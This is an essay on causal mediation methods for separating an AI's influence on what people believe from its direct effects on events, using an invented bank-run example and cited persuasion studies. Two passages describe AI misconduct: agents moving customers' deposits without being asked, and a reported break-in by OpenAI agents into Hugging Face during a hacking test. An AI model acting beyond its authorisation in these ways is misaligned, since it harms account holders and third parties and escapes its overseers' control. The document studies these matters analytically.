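# Separating an AI's influence on what a society believes from its effect on events

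## What it would mean to separate beliefs from events

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems change both what people believe and what happens. A chatbot that answers questions about politics or medicine mostly affects beliefs, while a software agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks such as payments for its user, mostly affects events. The two effects are hard to tell apart because so many events in a society depend on what people believe. People vote, vaccinate their children and move their savings based on their beliefs. Political scientists, psychologists, economists and philosophers have each worked on parts of the problem.

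An AI's *influence on beliefs* is the difference between what people believe with the AI and what they would have believed without it. Its *effect on events* is the difference between what happens with the AI and what would have happened without it. The *effect through belief* is the part of that effect that exists only because the AI changed what people believe. The *direct effect* is the part that would remain if people still believed what they would have believed without the AI.

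A hypothetical bank run shows why it is hard to separate an AI's influence on beliefs from its effect on events. A widely used AI assistant starts telling people who ask that a certain bank is unsound. Some depositors believe it and withdraw their savings. Meanwhile, AI agents that manage other customers' accounts react to the same signals and move the money elsewhere without being asked. Those customers have heard nothing about the bank. The bank runs out of cash and closes. Newspapers blame a loss of confidence, but only some of the money left because its owners had lost confidence in the bank.

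### Belief, attitude, act and event

A belief is something a person accepts as true, for instance that the bank cannot repay its depositors. Philosophers disagree about what it means to accept something as true. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) reviews several accounts: a belief may be a mental state whose content either matches the world or doesn't, a disposition to reason and act as if something were true, a stance the believer is obliged to give reasons for, or a degree of confidence high enough to act on.

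The choice affects how belief can be measured. If a belief is just a disposition to act, then a depositor who calls the bank unsound but leaves her savings there does not really believe it, and nobody can measure her belief without looking at her acts. Guingrich and her co-authors also partly tie belief to action. They use the term "belief offloading" when an AI's output helps to cause a belief, the person then reasons from it or acts on it, and it persists. That suits their purpose, but anyone who wants to find out whether changed beliefs lead to changed acts must first treat the two as separate. Most experiments do this by asking people how far they agree with a statement.

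An attitude is how far a person favours or agrees with something. "The bank is insolvent" expresses a belief and "the state should rescue it" an attitude, though surveys often measure both on the same scale. An act is something a person or an AI agent does, such as withdrawing money. An event is something that happens in the world, such as the bank's closure, and it may take thousands of acts to produce one.

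### What "a society believes" can mean

The simplest measure of what a society believes is the average probability its members give to a claim. This average doesn't show how their answers are distributed. Suppose everyone in one town gives a 30% chance that a new vaccine is dangerous, while in another town three in ten people are certain it is and the rest see no danger. Both towns average 30%, but three in ten people in the second will probably refuse the vaccine, while everyone in the first may hesitate and then take it.

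The third meaning is common knowledge, which neither the average nor the distribution captures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each come to class knowing that the instructor will be late. Each may think that she alone knows. Once one student says it aloud, everyone knows that everyone knows, and knows that everyone knows that, and so on without end. The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis of common knowledge in 1969.

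A puzzle in the same article shows why this matters for behaviour. Two diners have sauce on their faces, and each can see the other's face but not his own. The cook announces that at least one of them is messy and that he will keep ringing a bell until the messy ones have wiped their faces. Both already knew that at least one was messy. At the first ring neither moves. Each now reasons that if his own face were clean, the other man would have seen no mess, concluded that he himself was the messy one and wiped his face. At the second ring both wipe their faces.

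Depositors can be in the same position. Many may privately doubt a bank but leave their money there because they think everyone else trusts it. A public statement can lead them to withdraw it without increasing anyone's doubts, and a survey of their views on the bank's soundness alone would show no influence. An assistant that answers each user privately does not create common knowledge in this way, unless users know that others are getting the same answer.

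### Compared with what

Both quantities compare what happened with what would have happened without the AI. Nobody can observe both, because a depositor either read the assistant's answer or did not. Researchers get round this with a randomised experiment, in which they assign people by chance to a group that uses the AI or to a control group that does not. The groups are then alike on average in everything else, so the later difference between them estimates the AI's influence. Without random assignment, the comparison can be distorted by a confounder, a trait that affects both who uses the AI and what they do later. Nervous depositors ask about their bank more often and also withdraw more readily, so the assistant's users would withdraw more than other people even if it had no influence on them.

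*Just the Facts* (2026) investigated why talking to an AI weakens belief in conspiracy theories. Its control group also chatted with an AI, but about an irrelevant topic. This guards against regression to the mean, the tendency of people who give an extreme answer once to give a milder one the next time, whatever happens in between.

*What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) points out that randomly assigning people to a conversation identifies the effect of the assignment, but that identifying the effect of the conversation that follows requires further assumptions. In the paper's example, a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll are both assigned to an uncivil chatbot. They will presumably have very different conversations. A researcher who compares what was said, instead of comparing the groups, reintroduces the confounders that randomisation removed.

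Studies commonly report results in percentage points or standard deviations. Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages, so a rise from 40% to 45% is five percentage points. A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, a five-point shift on that scale is 0.2 standard deviations.

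An AI's influence on beliefs can depend on the *comparison case*, meaning what people would have without it. This may be no tool, a search engine or a different AI. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) ran trials that cover all three, reported in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. In the main trial, 1,147 UK residents were randomly assigned a chatbot or a search engine, which they used to research two political topics while leaving two others alone. Researching a topic moved people towards true statements and away from false ones, with a coefficient of 0.26 in the team's statistical model (95% interval 0.19 to 0.32). Using a chatbot instead of a search engine added 0.02 (−0.09 to 0.13). In a separate study of 1,711 people, instructing the chatbot to persuade or to flatter, instead of using its default instructions, added 0.03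 (−0.06 to 0.12).

The chatbots left people better informed than doing no research did, and made no detectable difference compared with searching. A small advantage or disadvantage relative to searching remains possible, because the team had decided in advance to treat anything within 0.05 of zero as negligible, and the interval for chatbots against search extends past that range on both sides.

Persuasion experiments show the same sensitivity. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven experiments on AI and belief or behaviour. Only three have a human baseline, meaning a measurement of what a person would have achieved in the AI's place, and these are the first three rows below. The last row comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), where the alternative was a 200-word message that the AI had written in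 advance.

| What people met | Shift reported for the AI | Difference from the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written political propaganda | 21.2 points | 1.8 points less than real covert propaganda |
| AI-written messages on policy | 9 points | 1 point more than the human baseline |
| Conversation with an AI about trivia | 17 points | 8 points more than with a human |
| Conversation with GPT-4o about politics | about 10 points (implied) | 2.9 points more than the written message |

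The propaganda result even changes sign depending on the comparison. The AI moved opinion a long way compared with no propaganda, but slightly less than the propaganda that states already produce. Neither figure is the true one in general, because the right comparison is with whatever people would otherwise have turned to. In the bank story, that might be a social media rumour with the same content, in which case the assistant's influence is small even if every depositor read its answer.

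An AI's effect on events is even harder to isolate than its influence on beliefs, because there is seldom a control group of other societies. Bengio and colleagues note that recorded cyberattacks have risen while attackers have adopted AI, and that the rise could be due to their use of AI or merely to better detection.

### Four routes

In the most familiar route, an AI changes what someone believes, and that belief changes what they do. Guingrich and her co-authors imagine a newcomer to Cambridge who asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, is told "Waitrose", an upmarket chain, and becomes a regular there, although his own views might have led him to the cheaper ALDI. This influence can be unintentional. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *AI and Epistemic Agency*, distinguishes deliberate manipulation from side effects, such as a feed that happens to leave out opposing voices. The influence also doesn't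 require a conversation. *AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas* (He, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI also affects ideas as a mediator and receiver of information. Both papers argue for mechanisms but do not measure their size. The depositors who withdrew their money after reading the assistant's answer are another example of this route. If the assistant had predicted the bank's failure, its forecast would have helped cause that failure.

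An AI can also affect events by acting directly, without persuading anyone. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in November 2026 that AI agents could speed up deposit runs, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). BTC-ECHO's *Bankansturm in Minuten?* describes his scenario as one in which no customer panics: software finds a better interest rate elsewhere and transfers the money, millions of times over. The transfers need not have anything to do with whether the bank is sound. US checking accounts pay 0.1% on average. An agent could find accounts paying between 3.3% and 5%, according to an economist's report cited in The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026). The account owners did decide to trust the agent, but that belief is about the agent, and they held it before anyone questioned the bank.

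This half of the bank story is still mostly hypothetical. The Paypers reports that Citigroup does not let outside agents log into customers' accounts, that JPMorgan Chase says it will block them too, and that Bank of America wants a human to approve money leaving an account. The experts in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) see technical hurdles and depositors' inertia as obstacles to such runs.

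An AI can also cause an event first, with news of the event then changing beliefs. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities, as the evaluation organisation METR described in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026). The break-in required no change in what the public believed, and public beliefs about AI agents could shift only once the news was out. Someone who surveyed the public afterwards without knowing the dates could easily conclude that the new beliefs had caused the event. In the bank story, beliefs and events soon affect each other, because reports of the agents' withdrawals frighten depositors who had never consulted the assistant.

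Some facts, such as a government's legitimacy or a note's status as money, consist partly of people's beliefs. The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known account of such facts in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995). A piece of paper counts as money because people collectively recognise it as money, and this status lets it do things its physical properties alone could not. A review in The New York Review of Books contrasts such facts with galaxies, which would exist even if no mind had ever applied the concept. Searle adds that institutional facts rest on physical ones, if only marks on paper or sounds from people's mouths. An AI could therefore damage a currency by wiping the ledgers, without changing anyone's mind. But if it persuaded everyone to stop treating the notes as money, they would cease to be money with no further step between the belief and the event, so all of that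 effect would go through belief by definition. Some critics reject Searle's picture and hold that actions and incentives explain money well enough. On their view, belief is one cause among others, and asking how much of the effect went through it is informative again.

Whether an AI can cause a bank run without changing beliefs depends on how "bank run" is defined. PYMNTS's *The Next Bank Run May Start With an AI Hack* defines it as depositors losing confidence and rushing to move their money, so a run requires a change in belief. The newsletter Fintech Takes uses the term for agents that each move a single user's deposits based on an individual assessment of that user's needs, which can happen without any change in belief. To test whether an AI caused an event without changing beliefs, an investigator has to pick an event that can be described without mentioning belief, such as the bank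 running out of cash by a certain day.

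## Split a total effect into a part through belief and a part around it

Suppose an investigator has established that the AI caused many of the withdrawals at the bank, and now wants to know how many of them happened because the AI changed what depositors believed. Causal mediation analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with such questions. In its vocabulary, the AI is the exposure, the withdrawal is the outcome, and the belief that the bank is unsound is the *mediator*, a variable on a path from the exposure to the outcome.

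Much of the theory comes from epidemiology. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, examined when a study can separate the direct effect of an exposure from the effect that passes through an intermediate variable. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first presented in 2001, gave general definitions of both effects. One of his examples is a birth-control pill that may cause blood clots directly but also prevents pregnancy, which makes clots more likely. The pill therefore reduces clots indirectly. In some populations the two effects could cancel out, and a trial would then find no total effect even though the pill does cause clots. An AI could likewise reduce withdrawals from a bank by reassuring depositors, and add to them by moving depositors' money elsewhere for a better interest rate, so that the total might hardly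 change.

### Four effects

The numbers in the bank example are invented. Suppose every depositor gets an assistant that answers questions about banks and can also move its user's money.

| | Believe the bank is unsound | Non-believers who withdraw | Believers who withdraw | All who withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the AI | 10% | 5% | 50% | 9.5% |
| With the AI | 40% | 15% | 80% | 41% |

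The last column is calculated from the others. Without the AI, 90% × 5% + 10% × 50% = 9.5%. With it, 60% × 15% + 40% × 80% = 41%. The AI makes withdrawal more likely whatever a depositor believes. Some who think the bank is sound leave because the assistant has found a better rate, and those who doubt it can now withdraw with one instruction instead of a trip to the branch. We assume for now that all these differences are causal.

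Let x be 1 with the AI and 0 without it. B(x) is the belief a depositor would hold under x, where 1 means "unsound" and 0 means "sound". Y(x) is 1 if she would withdraw under x and 0 if not. Y(x, b) is what she would do under x if somebody had set her belief to b. E is the average over all depositors.

The *total effect* is the difference between withdrawals with and without the AI, by whatever route:

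TE = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)] = 41 − 9.5 = 31.5 points

The *controlled direct effect* is the difference the AI makes when everyone's belief is fixed at the same value:

CDE(b) = E[Y(1, b)] − E[Y(0, b)]

This would be 15 − 5 = 10 points if everyone thought the bank was sound, and 80 − 50 = 30 points if everyone thought it was unsound. A regulator who could convince all depositors that the bank was safe, perhaps with a credible guarantee, would want the 10-point figure.

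The *natural direct effect* is the difference the AI makes when each depositor keeps the belief she would have had without it:

NDE = E[Y(1, B(0))] − E[Y(0)]

Since 90% would have thought the bank sound and 10% unsound, this is 90% × 10 + 10% × 30 = 12 points, which matches the direct effect defined at the outset. Pearl finds the same idea in a US court ruling on employment discrimination, where the central question was whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same.

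The *natural indirect effect* is the difference that the changed beliefs make on their own. The AI stays away, but each depositor gets the belief she would have had with it:

NIE = E[Y(0, B(1))] − E[Y(0)]

The AI turns 30% of depositors into believers. Without the AI, a believer is 45 percentage points more likely to withdraw than a non-believer, so the indirect effect, the part through belief, is 30% × 45 = 13.5 points. The indirect effect has no controlled version, because an experimenter who fixes the belief at any value blocks only the route through belief, and the AI could still move money for other reasons.

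### The six points that need both

The direct part alone and the belief part alone add up to 25.5 points, six points less than the total effect. The table below shows the share of depositors who would withdraw under each combination of beliefs and other AI effects.

| | Beliefs as without the AI | Beliefs as with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Other effects of the AI absent | 9.5% | 23% |
| Other effects of the AI present | 21.5% | 41% |

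Believing the bank unsound raises the chance of withdrawal by 45 points without the AI and by 65 points with it. The extra 20 points apply to the 30% of depositors whose belief the AI changed, so they contribute 6 points to the total effect (30% × 20). VanderWeele (2013), in *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect*, calls this contribution a "mediated interactive effect" and separates it from the direct and indirect effects. In the bank example, it comes from depositors who withdrew because the AI both worried them and made withdrawing easier, and who would have kept their money if it had done only one.

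For some people, the interaction can account for the whole effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when a doctor gives him a certain drug, and the drug helps him only in combination with aspirin. He recovers because of the treatment, but the drug has no natural direct effect on him, because without it he would have taken no aspirin, and the drug alone does nothing. Aspirin alone doesn't help him either.

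If the six points count as direct, belief's share of the total effect is 13.5 out of 31.5, or 43%. If they count as part of belief's effect, its share is 19.5 out of 31.5, or 62%. The share depends on which change one imagines first. Changing beliefs first adds 13.5 points, and the AI's other effects then add 18. In the opposite order, the AI's other effects add 12 points and the change in beliefs then adds 19.5. Pearl proves in general that the total effect equals the indirect effect of introducing the AI minus the direct effect of removing it again. The direct and indirect effects of introducing the AI sum to the total effect only in linear models, where a change and its reversal have equal and opposite effects.

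Both shares are correct answers to practical questions. If the developer stopped the assistant from commenting on banks but let it keep moving money, withdrawals would fall by 19.5 points. If the developer disabled the transfers but left the answers alone, the AI would still cause 13.5 points of withdrawals. The effect through belief, defined as the part that would vanish if the AI had not changed beliefs, includes the six-point difference between these figures. On that definition the share is 62%. But an investigator who reports only this share leaves out that disabling the transfers would also have prevented those six points. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, object to treating this term as a statistical nuisance and argue that it can carry important information for doctors.

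Another share, based on Robins and Greenland's work, is the fraction of the effect that controlling the mediator would prevent. If the regulator's guarantee convinced everyone, the AI's effect would shrink from 31.5 points to 10, so the guarantee would remove 68% of the effect, or 21.5 points. That is two points more than the effect through belief, because the guarantee would also remove the doubts of the 10% who would have doubted the bank without the AI. The AI did not cause their doubts, but it made them readier to act on them.

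None of these percentages makes sense when the parts have opposite signs. If an AI directly raises withdrawals by 20 points and lowers them by 18 by reassuring people, the total effect is two points, and the direct share is 1,000%. An investigator should then report each part in points and leave out the percentages.

### What the split assumes

All of this arithmetic treated the differences between believers and non-believers as effects of belief. With real data, that takes several assumptions. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, a guide for applied researchers, lists four conditions on confounding for the natural effects, which come to this in the bank example:

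1. No unmeasured factor affects both who has the AI and what they believe.
2. No unmeasured factor affects both who has the AI and who withdraws.
3. No unmeasured factor affects both belief and withdrawal.
4. The AI itself does not change any factor, measured or not, that affects both belief and withdrawal.

Assigning the AI at random secures conditions 1 and 2 but not condition 3, because whether people believe the AI is not randomised. According to Columbia Public Health's *Causal Mediation*, people often ignore this condition, and it can fail even in a randomised trial. For example, anxious depositors may be quicker both to conclude that the bank is in trouble and to withdraw their money for any reason. Anxiety would then explain some of the difference in withdrawals between believers and non-believers, but the split would wrongly count that part as an effect of belief.

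Robins and Greenland showed that a common way of estimating the direct effect can be biased. The method compares people who hold the same belief, some with the AI and some without it, and counts any remaining difference as the direct effect. Without the AI, one depositor in ten doubts the bank, and most of these doubters may be anxious people. With the AI, four in ten doubt it, including many calm people whom the assistant convinced. The method therefore compares anxious doubters without the AI to calmer doubters with it, even though the trial assigned the AI at random. In this case, that would make the AI's direct effect look smaller than it is.

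Robins and Greenland found that even a crossover trial, which here would observe the same people both with and without the AI, cannot separate the two effects without special assumptions. The trial would show how each depositor behaves in both conditions, but her belief changes at the same time as everything else the AI affects.

Condition 4 is stricter because measuring a factor that violates it does not solve the problem. Trust in AI advice is a likely example. People have some of this trust before they use the assistant, and months of useful answers may increase it. Trust makes a depositor more likely both to believe what the assistant tells her about the bank and to let it move her money.

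Suppose half of all depositors trust the AI. Of these, 70% believe the bank unsound, and 84% of the believers withdraw, against 45% of the non-believers. The other half behave as they would have without the AI: 10% believe the bank unsound, and 50% of believers and 5% of non-believers withdraw. Combining the two halves and rounding to whole percentages gives the figures for the AI in the first table. Across all depositors, the withdrawal rate is about 65 percentage points higher among believers than non-believers, but the gap is only 39 points among those who trust the AI and 45 among the rest.

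An investigator who ignores trust will therefore overestimate the effect of belief. Adjusting for trust as she would for age or income creates another problem, because the AI raised the trust she is holding fixed. To calculate the natural direct effect, she would need to know how much a depositor trusts AI advice with the assistant, which determines how readily the depositor lets the assistant act. She would also need to know how much the same depositor would have trusted such advice without the assistant, which partly determines what the depositor would have believed. No dataset contains both. *Inverse probability weighting-based mediation analysis for microbiome data* addresses the same problem in medical data and concludes that the natural effects generally cannot be identified in this situation, even with unlimited data of that kind.

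Models of this kind also make assumptions unrelated to confounding. Robins and Richardson (2010) point out in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* that these models assume a treatment has the same effect whether a person chose it or somebody imposed it. For the bank, a belief that a researcher induces would have to work like one the depositor formed herself. The models also assume that one person's outcome doesn't depend on the treatment other people receive. A bank run breaks this assumption almost by definition, since each withdrawal gives the remaining depositors a reason to withdraw too. The figures above can therefore at best describe the first depositors to act, before they have seen what others are doing.

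### Two incompatible worlds

The natural direct effect depends on Y(1, B(0)), how a depositor would behave in a world with the AI if she held the belief she would have had in a world without it. She can live in only one of these worlds, and statisticians have argued for decades about such *cross-world* quantities. Naimi (2014) reviewed the dispute for epidemiologists, partly because a recent guide to mediation analysis written for them had not mentioned it.

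The objection is that, without further assumptions, the natural direct effect does not correspond to a comparison in any experiment that manipulates only the exposure, the mediator and the outcome, as Robins and Richardson explain. Pearl's theory yields an estimate only if we assume that, among depositors with the same measured traits, what a depositor would do with the AI at a given belief is unrelated to what she would have believed without it. Robins and Richardson construct a case in which this assumption gives the wrong natural direct effect, even though all of the model's predictions about possible experiments are correct. A researcher in that situation could run every experiment on the three variables and never discover her mistake. Critics who hold that science should make only refutable claims conclude that such a theory isn't scientific.

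Robins and Richardson do not fully agree with these critics. They note that many experiments that are possible in principle are unethical or impractical, and that experiments also rest on untestable assumptions. They show that weaker assumptions still give bounds on the natural direct effect, but not a single value.

The bank figures show how such bounds work. A hypothetical trial randomly assigns both the AI and the belief. With the AI, 15% of depositors withdraw if they think the bank sound and 80% if they think it unsound. If nobody who would leave a sound bank would stay with an unsound one, the 15% would withdraw whatever they believed. Some of the 10% who would have doubted the bank without the AI may withdraw only because of their doubts. The trial does not show how many, because it replaced people's own beliefs with assigned ones. The number could be anywhere from none of the 10%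 to all of them.

So between 15% and 25% would withdraw if the AI were present but they kept their original beliefs. Without the AI, 9.5% do. The natural direct effect is therefore between 5.5 and 15.5 points, and the effect through belief is between 16 and 26 points. The earlier figure of 12 points is within the range for the direct effect, but singling it out requires the cross-world assumption. Even without that assumption, the investigator can say that belief accounts for at least half of the total effect.

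### Ways round the objection

Pearl defends the natural effects on the grounds that some practical decisions depend on them. A firm deciding whether to conceal a decision from a competitor, for example, needs to estimate what the decision would achieve if the competitor went on behaving as though nothing had happened. The firm only has to keep the news from getting out, which disables one path and leaves everything else alone; it does not have to control the competitor's behaviour. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) makes the same point a requirement, holding that the natural direct effect is "empirically meaningful" only if researchers make clear how they could carry out the intervention.

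Robins and Richardson develop this into a general reply. Their running example is a trial in which smoking may cause heart attacks partly by raising blood pressure. If an exposure consists of separable parts that each act through only one path, an ordinary experiment on the parts would give the cross-world quantity. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* describes the approach as splitting the exposure into components that affect the outcome through different pathways.

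Software suits this approach unusually well because a developer can switch its functions on and off. A researcher could randomly give depositors no assistant, one that only answers questions, one that only moves money, or one that does both. If the answers affected withdrawals only through belief and the transfers never affected belief, the four groups would withdraw at rates of 9.5%, 23%, 21.5% and 41%, and the researcher could estimate the six-point interaction without any cross-world assumption. Either condition could fail, because an answer about the bank may include instructions for closing an account, and a notice that the assistant has moved a depositor's savings may make her wonder about the bank. Robins and Richardson value the exercise partly because it shows when the required intervention is far-fetched.

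*Interventional effects* also avoid the cross-world quantity. Researchers imagine giving each depositor a belief drawn at random from those that people like her hold with the AI, or from those they hold without it, so they don't need to know what she herself would have believed in the other world. Where the four conditions hold, the results for the bank are the same as before, 12 points around belief and 19.5 through it. Unlike natural effects, interventional effects can still be identified when the AI changes a common cause such as trust, as long as researchers measure that cause.

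In the trust example, the correction is large. If everyone has the AI and each person is given a 10% chance of believing the bank is unsound, about 49% of those who trust the AI would withdraw (90% × 45% + 10% × 84%), as would 9.5% of the rest, for an average of 29%. With a 40% chance, the average would be 42%. If trust makes no difference to withdrawals when there is no assistant to trust, the interventional direct effect is 19.7 points and the effect through belief is 12.6, nearly the reverse of the first estimate. Belief's share drops from 62% to 39%.

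The random draw has two drawbacks. First, the two parts now add up to a little over 32 points instead of about 31.5, because the draw breaks the link between trust and belief that exists among real depositors. Second, and more seriously, an interventional effect through belief can exist even if the AI caused nobody to withdraw by changing their mind. For example, if the AI convinces only people who would never bother to move their money, a random draw would give some of their new beliefs to people who act on what they believe, and withdrawals would rise. The interventional effect is therefore a fair guide to what would happen if a campaign changed the distribution of beliefs, but a weaker guide to what caused past withdrawals.

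Investigators often have only data in which nobody manipulated belief. They can then use *sensitivity analysis*, which means assuming an unmeasured common cause of a certain strength, recalculating the split, and repeating this for a range of strengths. In the original bank figures, believers withdraw 45 points more often than non-believers without the AI and 65 points more often with it. Suppose that anxiety accounts for 15 points of each gap and adds a fixed amount to anyone's chance of withdrawing. Belief then raises that chance by 30 points without the AI and by 50 with it. The AI still creates believers among 30% of depositors, so the belief part alone falls from 13.5 to 9 points and the full effect through belief falls from 19.5 to 15. The total effect stays the same because the trial assigned the AI at random, so belief's share of it falls from 43–62% to 29–48%.

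The analysis can show how strong the hidden cause would have to be to overturn a conclusion, but not how strong it is. In this example, anxiety would have to explain the entire 45-point gap for belief to have no effect of its own. An investigator can compare that with how much of the gap the traits she measured explain. If age, income and past withdrawals together explain only five points, a hidden trait that explains 45 is implausible, though not impossible.

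The most direct remedy is to manipulate the mediator as well as the exposure. Robins and Greenland found that a trial that randomises both the exposure and an intervention to block the mediator can separate direct from indirect effects, but only if exposure and mediator never interact. The two interact in the bank example, so such a trial would give the controlled direct effects of 10 and 30 points, and with them the 68% that a fully convincing guarantee would prevent, but not the natural effects.

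Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto proposed a more ambitious crossover design in 2013. The researcher sets the mediator as well as the treatment, unlike in the crossover trial that Robins and Greenland rejected. In a version for the bank, a participant would first decide about her savings without the AI, and the researcher would record her belief. She would then decide again with the AI, while the researcher held her belief at its recorded value. The difference between her two decisions would be her own natural direct effect, and both halves of the cross-world quantity would come from her.

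This design works only if the first round does not influence the second. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) discusses adapting it to conjoint experiments, in which people choose between options whose features the researcher varies at random, and warns that the assumption may be rather strong within a single study. Interviewing people again weeks later would make it more plausible but cost more. Even then, a participant who has thought hard about whether her bank might fail will probably remember doing so in the second round. The design also assumes that the researcher can hold the participant's belief about the bank fixed while the AI is there, without also changing her trust, mood or other beliefs.

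## Check whether a belief can be changed on its own

Most ways of splitting the AI's effect on withdrawals assume that someone can change a depositor's belief about the bank, or hold it fixed, without changing anything else about her. A doctor can do this with the dose of a drug, but researchers can affect a belief only by showing or telling people something, which nearly always has other effects too.

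### Fat-handed interventions

The philosopher James Woodward developed one of the most influential accounts of what a clean intervention would be. *The Network Theory of Psychiatric Disorders* lists his four criteria. For a researcher who wants to know whether doubting the bank makes depositors withdraw, they come to this:

1. The intervention changes whether the depositor believes the bank is unsound.
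2. It works like a switch, so that her other sources of information no longer affect what she believes about the bank.
3. It affects her withdrawal only through that belief.
4. It is unrelated to any other cause of withdrawal that bypasses the belief.

*Causal discovery and the problem of psychological interventions* (Eronen, 2020) argues that attempts to change a psychological state seldom meet such criteria. They are typically *fat-handed*, meaning they change several variables at once. They are also *soft*, meaning they push a variable in some direction without fully determining its value. For example, an assistant that tells a depositor her bank is unsound may also frighten her, remind her of her savings and change how much she trusts the assistant. She may also not believe what it tells her.

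Eronen's objection is to experiments that try to manipulate a psychological cause, not to those that manipulate something outside the mind. A researcher can therefore assign an AI at random and measure what people then believe. The objection applies when she wants to know what effects the changed belief had.

Researchers can handle softness if it is the only problem. In the invented bank figures, the change in beliefs turned 30% of depositors into doubters and by itself raised withdrawals by 13.5 points. Suppose a trial tests an assistant that only answers questions, and its answers affect withdrawals only through this belief. The researcher can divide 13.5 by 0.30 and conclude that doubt raises the chance of withdrawal by 45 points among those whose minds the assistant changed. Economists call this method *instrumental variables*. Now suppose the answers also have an alarming tone, which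 raises overall withdrawals by another three points, all among people whose belief about the bank stays the same. The same division now gives 55 points, and the researcher can't tell from the data that ten of them come from the tone rather than from doubt.

Some, but not all, links between beliefs cause similar errors. A depositor who decides that her bank is unsound may infer that her salary won't arrive on Friday. If that worry makes her withdraw her money, the withdrawal is still an effect of her belief about the bank. But suppose the assistant convinced her by claiming that regulators hide banks' losses. She may then withdraw because she no longer trusts regulators, and might have done so even if she had thought her own bank was an exception. Similarly, her fear is part of the belief's effect only if the belief caused it, rather than the assistant's tone. A survey taken afterwards would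 show that she is afraid, but not which of the two caused the fear.

Some philosophers doubt that a perfectly clean intervention on a belief is the right standard. A switch that fixed a depositor's belief whatever she read or heard would cut it off from her reasons for holding it. *Interventionism and mental surgery* (Kaiserman 2018) discusses John Campbell's claim that Woodward's account needs amending for psychology because of this "surgical" requirement. Investigators of AI influence have a practical reason to share the worry, because they want to know about beliefs that people form by weighing what an assistant tells them.

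Eronen later weakened his conclusion. In an earlier version of the paper, Eronen (2018) held that there were no conceptual tools for drawing causal conclusions from interventions that are both fat-handed and soft. By 2020 he claimed only that nobody knows how far such interventions can support such conclusions. In *Interventionism for the Intentional Stance*, Eronen also describes misinformation experiments in which he thinks researchers do isolate particular beliefs. Participants watch an event, such as a pickpocket in a black hat stealing a wallet. They are later told, falsely, that the hat was red, and when asked about the event they report a red hat.

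The hat experiment is a counterexample to the claim that beliefs can never be targeted, but it is an easy case. Hardly anything else in a participant's life depends on the colour of the hat, while a belief about her bank affects her rent and her plans. The behaviour in the experiment is also just a report of the belief. It is much easier to show that a false statement changes what people say about a hat than to show that the resulting belief, and nothing else about the statement, makes them do something.

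Political scientists reached a similar view on statistical grounds. In *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* (2010), Bullock, Green and Ha welcome experiments on mediators as an improvement, since analyses without them are likely to be biased, but warn that some threats to mediation analysis remain even in experiments. In another article, Green, Ha and Bullock (2010) conclude that studying mediation takes an extensive programme of experiments, and that even sophisticated designs need strong assumptions.

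A common two-step design can give the wrong answer even when its interventions are perfectly clean, because it combines averages over different people. Suppose that in one experiment the AI raises doubt by 30 percentage points on average, and in another, which changes belief directly, doubt raises withdrawals by 45 points on average. Multiplying the two gives an effect through belief of 13.5 points. But the AI might convince 60% of one half of depositors, whose savings are insured and who never act on their doubts, and nobody in the other half, where doubt would raise withdrawals by 90 points. Both averages would be the same, yet the AI's effect through belief would be zero. Eronen likewise warns that causal findings about a population do not support conclusions about individuals.

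### Placebos, matched messages and corrections

The simplest partial remedy is a placebo conversation, like the irrelevant chat in the conspiracy-theory experiment. Suppose 10% of people withdraw their money after no conversation, 12% after a chat about gardening and 30% after a chat about the bank. Chatting itself accounts for two percentage points. The other 18 combine the effect of the belief with the effects of anything else specific to talking about a bank, such as being reminded of one's savings. A chat about past bank failures would be a closer placebo, but it might also make people doubt their own bank, and the comparison would then subtract part of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

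The researcher can instead write two messages that differ only in their claim. Both might cite the same audit, in the same tone and length, but one reports that the bank has enough capital and the other that it doesn't. This removes differences in style and source, but people can still draw inferences from a claim they don't believe. A depositor who trusts her bank may read that an audit found a shortfall, dismiss the finding, and still withdraw her money because she expects other readers to panic. To detect this, the researcher must also ask participants what they think others believe.

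A researcher can correct the belief afterwards to test whether its effect disappears too. Suppose the assistant's warning raises the share of doubters from 10% to 40%, and the share who plan to withdraw from 10% to 30%. The researcher then tells a random half of the participants that the warning was false, and in that half doubters fall to 15% and planned withdrawals to 20%. Removing 25 points of doubt removed 10 points of withdrawals, so removing all 30 would remove about 12 if the relationship is linear. The other eight points of the original 20-point rise would then have some other cause. But the correction is also fat-handed. If it soothes people as well as changing their belief, this calculation attributes part of the soothing's effect to belief. The correction also comes too late for people who have already moved their money, so the experiment has to use plans or a fictitious bank.

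Several manipulations of the same belief make a better test than one, as long as their side effects differ. The changes in this invented example are in percentage points.

| What people met | Rise in doubters | Rise in withdrawals | Withdrawals per point of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| An auditor's report | 20 | 9 | 0.45 |
| A chart of the bank's share price | 10 | 4.5 | 0.45 |
| A friend's warning | 12 | 5.4 | 0.45 |
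| The AI assistant | 30 | 31.5 | 1.05 |

A dry report, a chart and a friend are unlikely to produce the same mixture of fear, attention and trust, so the constant ratio suggests that the change in belief itself produces the effect. At that ratio, the doubt the AI caused accounts for 13.5 points, and the remaining 18 need another explanation. This matches the earlier split for the case where beliefs change first.

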